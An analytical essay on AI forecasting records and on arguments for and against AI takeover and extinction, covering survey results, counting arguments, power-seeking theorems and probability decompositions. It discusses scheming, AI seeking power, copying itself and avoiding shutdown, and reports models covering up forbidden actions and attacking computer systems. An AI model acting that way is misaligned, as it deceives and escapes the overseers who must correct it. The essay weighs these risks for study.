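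In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic to calculate that AI made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. So even forecasters with one of the best recent records failed to foresee this speed-up a few months ahead. They all now think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

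Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, though many people remain sceptical. Much of this agreement rests on a single METR report, so it is weaker evidence than if the same number of people had reached the conclusion independently.

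Superforecasters had raised their forecasts earlier in the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP survey from April and May that repeated a question from nine months before. Respondents rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them.

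On two other questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts. They expect AI to complete software tasks that take people eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028, while the experts' median is 2030. The second question was when most panel members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming they do before 2100. It was defined in the survey as AI that outdoes 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job at a reasonable cost. The superforecasters' median is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP* after treating forecasts like these, of what panel members would say, as forecasts of what would happen.

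### What did the experts know?

If experts' advantage over superforecasters came from understanding neural networks, people with more technical knowledge should forecast better. None of these tournaments and surveys tests this directly. In LEAP's second round, for example, 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists, and the rest were economists, think-tank researchers and people working in industry. A direct test would compare forecasts from machine-learning researchers and informed outsiders who had been given the same figures on past progress.

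The closest thing to such a test involves one researcher, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. In 2021 he ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI test scores for June 2022. They expected a score of about 13% on the MATH benchmark, up from 7%, but AI scored 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast had been even lower than theirs, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. A year later his forecasts were much more accurate, and the results fell near the middle of his ranges. The most likely reason is that he had just seen how fast the scores could rise.

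The forum post *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* argues that experts' AI timelines deserve less trust because nobody has a theory of why deep learning works so well. On this view, researchers without such a theory judge from the visible pace of progress, much as a lay person does. A commenter replied that this would imply trusting experts who do understand their systems, which would have been a mistake 50 years ago. Herbert Simon, for example, had helped write some of the first AI programs and knew exactly how they worked, yet in 1965 he forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. His case shows that understanding a system is not enough to forecast well, but the post may still be right about how today's experts form their views.

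Following recent trends closely explains more of the record. Todd traces his errors to two extrapolation mistakes. He expected progress to slow halfway back to its pre-2024 pace, and he treated gains as equal steps when they were closer to equal multiples. Suppose a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 12% two years later, while continuing to double gives 64%. Correcting these mistakes made Todd's forecasts more accurate, and neither correction required knowledge of how networks learn.

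Some people also have inside information. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. Experts had started much higher but, according to a reader's comment on that post, lowered their figure after talking with the others. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 two months before the tournament ended, and Altman later said it had cost more than $100 million. Anyone at OpenAI who knew the cost could have seen that the 2030 forecast was already out of date. Company heads see unreleased models and spending plans, which may explain why their forecasts were closer than most, though they also gain from sounding optimistic.

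Experts may be more hopeful about their own field, since people tend to choose work they think will succeed. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, found a similar difference among AI researchers. People from a conference on artificial general intelligence gave 2040 as their median date for human-level AI, while a sample of the most cited AI researchers gave 2050. The tournament's climate results also fit this explanation, because the experts there were the more hopeful group and were further from the truth.

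### Why a few fast years favour optimists

The tournament's four AI results favour the experts, but they are not four separate pieces of evidence. The experts' probabilities for the actual outcomes were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. Once we know that scores on MATH rose faster than expected, it is not very surprising that scores on MMLU did too. If the four results amount to a single event, they favour the experts by a factor of only two to four.

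The same problem makes it hard to tell skill from temperament. Someone who knows nothing about AI and always answers "faster than people think" would get four independent questions all right one time in 16, if each had an even chance of going that way. If all four depended on one underlying trend, that person would get them all right half the time. Simon's optimism failed in a slow period, but it would have looked like insight after 2021.

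More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including some on climate technology, public health emergencies and nuclear weapons, where expecting fast AI progress is little help. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

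## Does knowledge of today's AI support forecasts of its long-run outcomes?

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction from AI, and their short-run accuracy did not show whose estimate to believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a long-run forecast doesn't need a record of short-run accuracy. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop companies from building AI more capable than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that the final result of building such AI is easier to predict than the events leading up to it.

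### Melting ice

Quirk quotes two examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* We don't know which numbers a lottery will draw, but we can be nearly certain that a particular ticket will lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after someone drops it into hot water, but we know the ice will melt.

These forecasts are good because we have a reason to treat the possible outcomes as equally likely. Lottery organisers design the draw to make them so. In the glass, collisions shuffle the molecules so thoroughly that no arrangement is more likely than another, and in almost every arrangement the water is liquid. For the same reason, if 100 molecules move freely around a box, the chance of finding them all in the left half is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

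The argument about AI needs more premises. It can be set out like this:

| | Premise | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unless something stops them, companies will build AI that outdoes people at almost every mental task | A claim about future systems, based on trends and the companies' aims |
| 2 | They will build it by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well, without anyone writing in its goals | Mechanism for today's systems, and a claim that future methods will be similar |
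| 3 | The system will have goals, and they will not be the ones its makers intended | Partly mechanism, but mostly an analogy with evolution |
| 4 | Whatever its goals, taking resources and control from people will help it achieve them | Reasoning about what is useful to any planner, and a claim about future systems |
| 5 | People will be unable to stop it | A claim about future systems |
| 6 | Everyone will die, as a side effect of what it does | Follows if premises 3 to 5 hold and its goals give little weight to human survival |

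MIRI's *The Problem* supports the first premise by pointing out that the leading companies say they want to build AI that can do anything a person can. The second premise is a good description of how developers train networks now. Most of the dispute is about the third and fourth.

The third premise draws on an analogy with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex. Those people later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong in a similar way, producing systems whose goals went along with good answers during training but lead to different behavior afterwards.

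This is a good reason to think such a mismatch is possible, but it is only one case, and training differs from evolution in important ways. Gradient descent uses the error to correct every weight at every step, whereas evolution only affects which animals reproduce. Developers can also test a system and retrain it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the book offers an extended metaphor instead of a testable theory.

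An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the third premise better than the analogy does. Their bracket-sorting networks all did well in training but followed different rules on unfamiliar strings, so good training results do not show what a network will do outside training. But the experiment can't show how far a much more capable system's goals would be from the intended ones.

### Are there more bad goals than good ones?

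Many people fill this gap with a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that very few of the goals an AI could have are compatible with our survival, so we should expect it to end up with one that isn't.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a post on the AI Optimists blog, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn arithmetic. They describe a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. Each of the other 99,999,008 problems has 19,999 possible answers, and almost every way of answering them all gets nearly all of them wrong. Counting would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems,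 but such networks do learn to add.

Some networks are almost perfect on their training examples but do no better than chance on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by rewarding a network for doing badly on examples outside its training set. Ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right, although the bad networks were nearby in parameter space. Gradient descent is therefore far from a random choice among the networks that fit the training data.

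Belrose and Pope's criticism mainly concerns "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it can safely stop. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. This is much too confident, because refuting one argument for scheming is not evidence that it won't happen. Jack Lindsey's report that Anthropic's models had tried to cover up forbidden actions makes 0.1% harder to defend, although it doesn't prove that the models were scheming in this sense.

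In the comments on the post, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected argument, in which each possible behaviour is weighted by how likely training is to produce it instead of being counted once. Simple rules such as addition correspond to many more settings of a network's parameters than arbitrary lists of answers do, so the corrected argument predicts that networks will learn to add. Another commenter added that a system able to plan ahead would give the right answers in training whatever its goals, because that would best help it achieve them later. If so, a system's right answers in training are poor evidence that its goals are good.

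The corrected argument is sound, but its conclusion now depends on the weights, and nobody knows them for goals. One commenter cited an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The program learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Putting the coin somewhere else in about 2% of the training levels fixed the problem. This suggests that developers can correct a wrong goal with a small change to training if they know which situations would reveal it. But it would be hard to test a very capable system by giving it a real opportunity to seize power.

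### Would an AI want power?

The fourth premise has mathematical support. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning value to outcomes, the best choice is one that keeps more options open. Suppose an AI can be shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign four different values to the four outcomes in every possible order, shutdown is best in 6 of the 24 orders. If staying on led to a choice among 99 outcomes, shutdown would be best in one order in a hundred.

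Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usefulness of power falls far short of supporting the forecast that AI agents will try to take permanent control from humanity. An agent may not pursue power even if it would help achieve its goals, and an agent that pursues some power may not try to take permanent control. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

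Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how we count. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with 900 harmless ones, in which the AI does something like counting sheep and can never leave. With 99 other outcomes, the best outcome is a harmless one in about 90% of the possible rankings of the outcomes. Unless this change would really make most AIs safe, we can't infer much about what an AI will choose from the number of states. He also objects that an AI does not get its values at random. We don't expect someone to rob an old woman just because there are more ways to harm her than to help her.

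These are strong objections to using the theorem as a forecast. Turner himself has since criticised similar arguments, writing that AI alignment research is "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas". Thorstad's evidence that AI is becoming safer is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer to a question is a poor guide to what it will do when carrying out a task, and Lindsey reports that models have attacked real computer systems.

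Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly answers Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer a position that gives it a wider range of possible results, for some definitions of "wider". But many positions cannot be ranked this way. For example, if there are ten possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one, leaving the other nine equally likely, while another lets it raise the probability of any one to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each.

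| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Is happy with anything except one outcome | 100% chance of success | 92% |
| Wants only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

We can't say which position the agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals. But Tarsney shows that this uncertainty largely disappears if the agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, since an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome can satisfy nearly any goal. Power-seeking is therefore easier to predict in a world where one AI could defeat everyone else than in one where many AIs, companies and governments hold each other back. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises its expected success, and he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

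### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a more cautious method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke the forecast into six steps, estimated the probability of each one if the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. The table shows his estimates and how the result changes if each one moves by about 15 percentage points.

| Step, by 2070 | Lower | Carlsmith | Higher |
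|---|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford very capable AI that plans and acts | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| Giving it the right goals is much harder than making it attractive to use | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Some systems with wrong goals seek power and do great damage | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| This grows until humanity loses all control | 25% | 40% | 55% |
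| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| All six | 0.8% | 5% | 18% |

Two people could easily differ by 15 percentage points on any of these steps, yet the highest total is more than 20 times the lowest. Carlsmith had raised his own total to more than 10% by 2022.

Yudkowsky has long distrusted forecasts that multiply the probabilities of successive steps, because adding steps makes almost anything look unlikely. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who gets through the early stages is often stronger than people thought, so the later probabilities should rise, and forecasters tend not to raise them enough.

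A forecast also depends on which outcome is broken into steps. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, sceptics argue that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while people worried about AI argue that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If survival required six independent things, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival would be about 26%.

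Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that forecasters are also unsure of the probabilities they multiply. Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average risk over the eight combinations is 12.5%, but the risk is 73% in one combination and about 8% or less in the other seven. Bates's own average was about 1.6%, and he concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

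That may be true, but people who have to decide before they know which case they are in should still use the average. The average also depends on whether the uncertainties are linked. If one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control AI, makes all three steps either 10% or 90% likely, with equal odds, the average risk rises from 12.5% to 36.5%.

### Can anyone justify a number?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability, including past cases and theory. Insurers use past cases, but nothing that has happened is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Astronomers use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have seen thousands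 of small impacts, from which they can calculate how often large impacts should occur, and they can estimate what size of asteroid would cause a global catastrophe, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

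Past accuracy can't show who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Her forecasts differ from the other's on only about one event in a hundred, and on those events her average Brier score is worse by about 0.00003. Showing reliably that she is the worse forecaster would take around a trillion forecasts. Someone who gives a 1% forecast when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

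They are right that these numbers are not measurements, and that averaging many guesses doesn't produce a measurement. But their argument counts against low estimates as much as high ones. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a forecast about extinction. A reader raised much the same objection in a comment on their essay. Their defence is that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify the estimates they rely on. This is a reasonable principle for a government, but it concerns who should bear the burden of proof rather than how large the risk is.

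Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) goes further and forecasts that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. That forecast rests on an analogy with earlier technologies, so it needs the same scrutiny as the analogy with evolution.

### Twenty-two people try to change each other's minds

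In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Both groups read, argued and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

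At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the figures do not represent experts or superforecasters in general.

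Rosenberg and colleagues asked each participant how the risk would change if particular things happened by 2030. The table gives the medians.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: if it happens | Worried: if not | Sceptics: if it happens | Sceptics: if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
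| Superforecasters change their minds about it | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 24% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

Different evidence would change the two groups' minds. The worried group cared most about whether alignment research was succeeding. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour, or new technologies that could kill everyone. Progress in mathematics would have changed little for either group, so this year's famous proofs are not the evidence they were waiting for. Faster American economic growth would not have changed the mind of the typical member of either group.

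One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether testers would find AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics put the chance of testers finding such AI by 2030 at 1%. The attacks and cover-ups that Lindsey describes do not meet all the question's criteria, but they suggest that 1% was too low.

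No test is likely to change the sceptics' estimates much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A surprising result could still change a sceptic's estimate a great deal.

The groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, an enormous loss of population or widespread misery over the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

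Much of the remaining disagreement came from the two sides' starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Studying today's neural networks more closely would not show which starting point is better.

### Is AI like the climate?

Yudkowsky and Soares treat forecasting AI like forecasting the climate, where a prediction can hold regardless of today's weather. They think the outcome will be the same no matter which company builds superhuman AI first or what happens along the way.

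Climate scientists can calculate roughly how much warming carbon dioxide causes, but nobody has measured how strongly training pushes a very capable AI system's goals away from the intended ones, or established whether better training would overcome this. AI also has no clear equivalent of the climate scenario in which the world does nothing about emissions. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies try to make AI do what users want anyway, because this makes it a better product. A forecast of what will happen if nobody works on safety therefore describes a world that is unlikely to exist.

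AI may be more like the systems Lorenz described, which can settle into different lasting climates depending on how they start. A company that detects and corrects bad goals in its first very capable systems might end up with later ones that help it keep doing so, while a company that misses them might never get another chance. If so, the outcome depends on details of how AI develops. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's methods are so inadequate that such details will make no difference, but this claim needs evidence, and the ice cube example can't provide it.

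The evidence supports some forecasts about AI much better than others:

| Claim | Kind of forecast | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Training can push a system towards behaviour nobody intended | Tendency | Strong: experimenters have produced it repeatedly, though its strength varies |
| Some future systems trained in similar ways will act on goals their makers did not choose | Pattern | Good, but it covers harmless oddities as well as disasters |
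| A system with such goals that could easily take nearly all power would do so | Conditional | Some, from Tarsney's proofs, if the system plans as he assumes |
| AI will cause human extinction by 2100 | Event | Weak: people's estimates differ more than a hundredfold |

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast that leaves open whether or when anyone will build superhuman AI. But it presents the outcome as nearly certain once someone does, which requires every later premise to be nearly certain too. The evidence for the third and fourth premises is strong enough to take the danger seriously, but it does not justify that much confidence.

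### Forecasts that change what people build

The forecast also depends on how people respond to the risk. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates during the 2023 project said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so the company seems to have been responding to what it expected future models might do. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

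A forecast that AI will soon be extremely powerful, even one meant as a warning, can also persuade people to build it before somebody else does. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

If companies take precautions because of a warning and no catastrophe follows, nobody will be able to tell from the outcome alone whether the warning was wrong. The same problem arose with Imperial College's projection of COVID-19 deaths in Britain, but epidemiologists could check parts of their model against other countries and later waves. For AI, the closest equivalent is to test the warning's individual premises on systems not yet capable enough to do great harm, but developers would have to assume that more capable systems will behave similarly.
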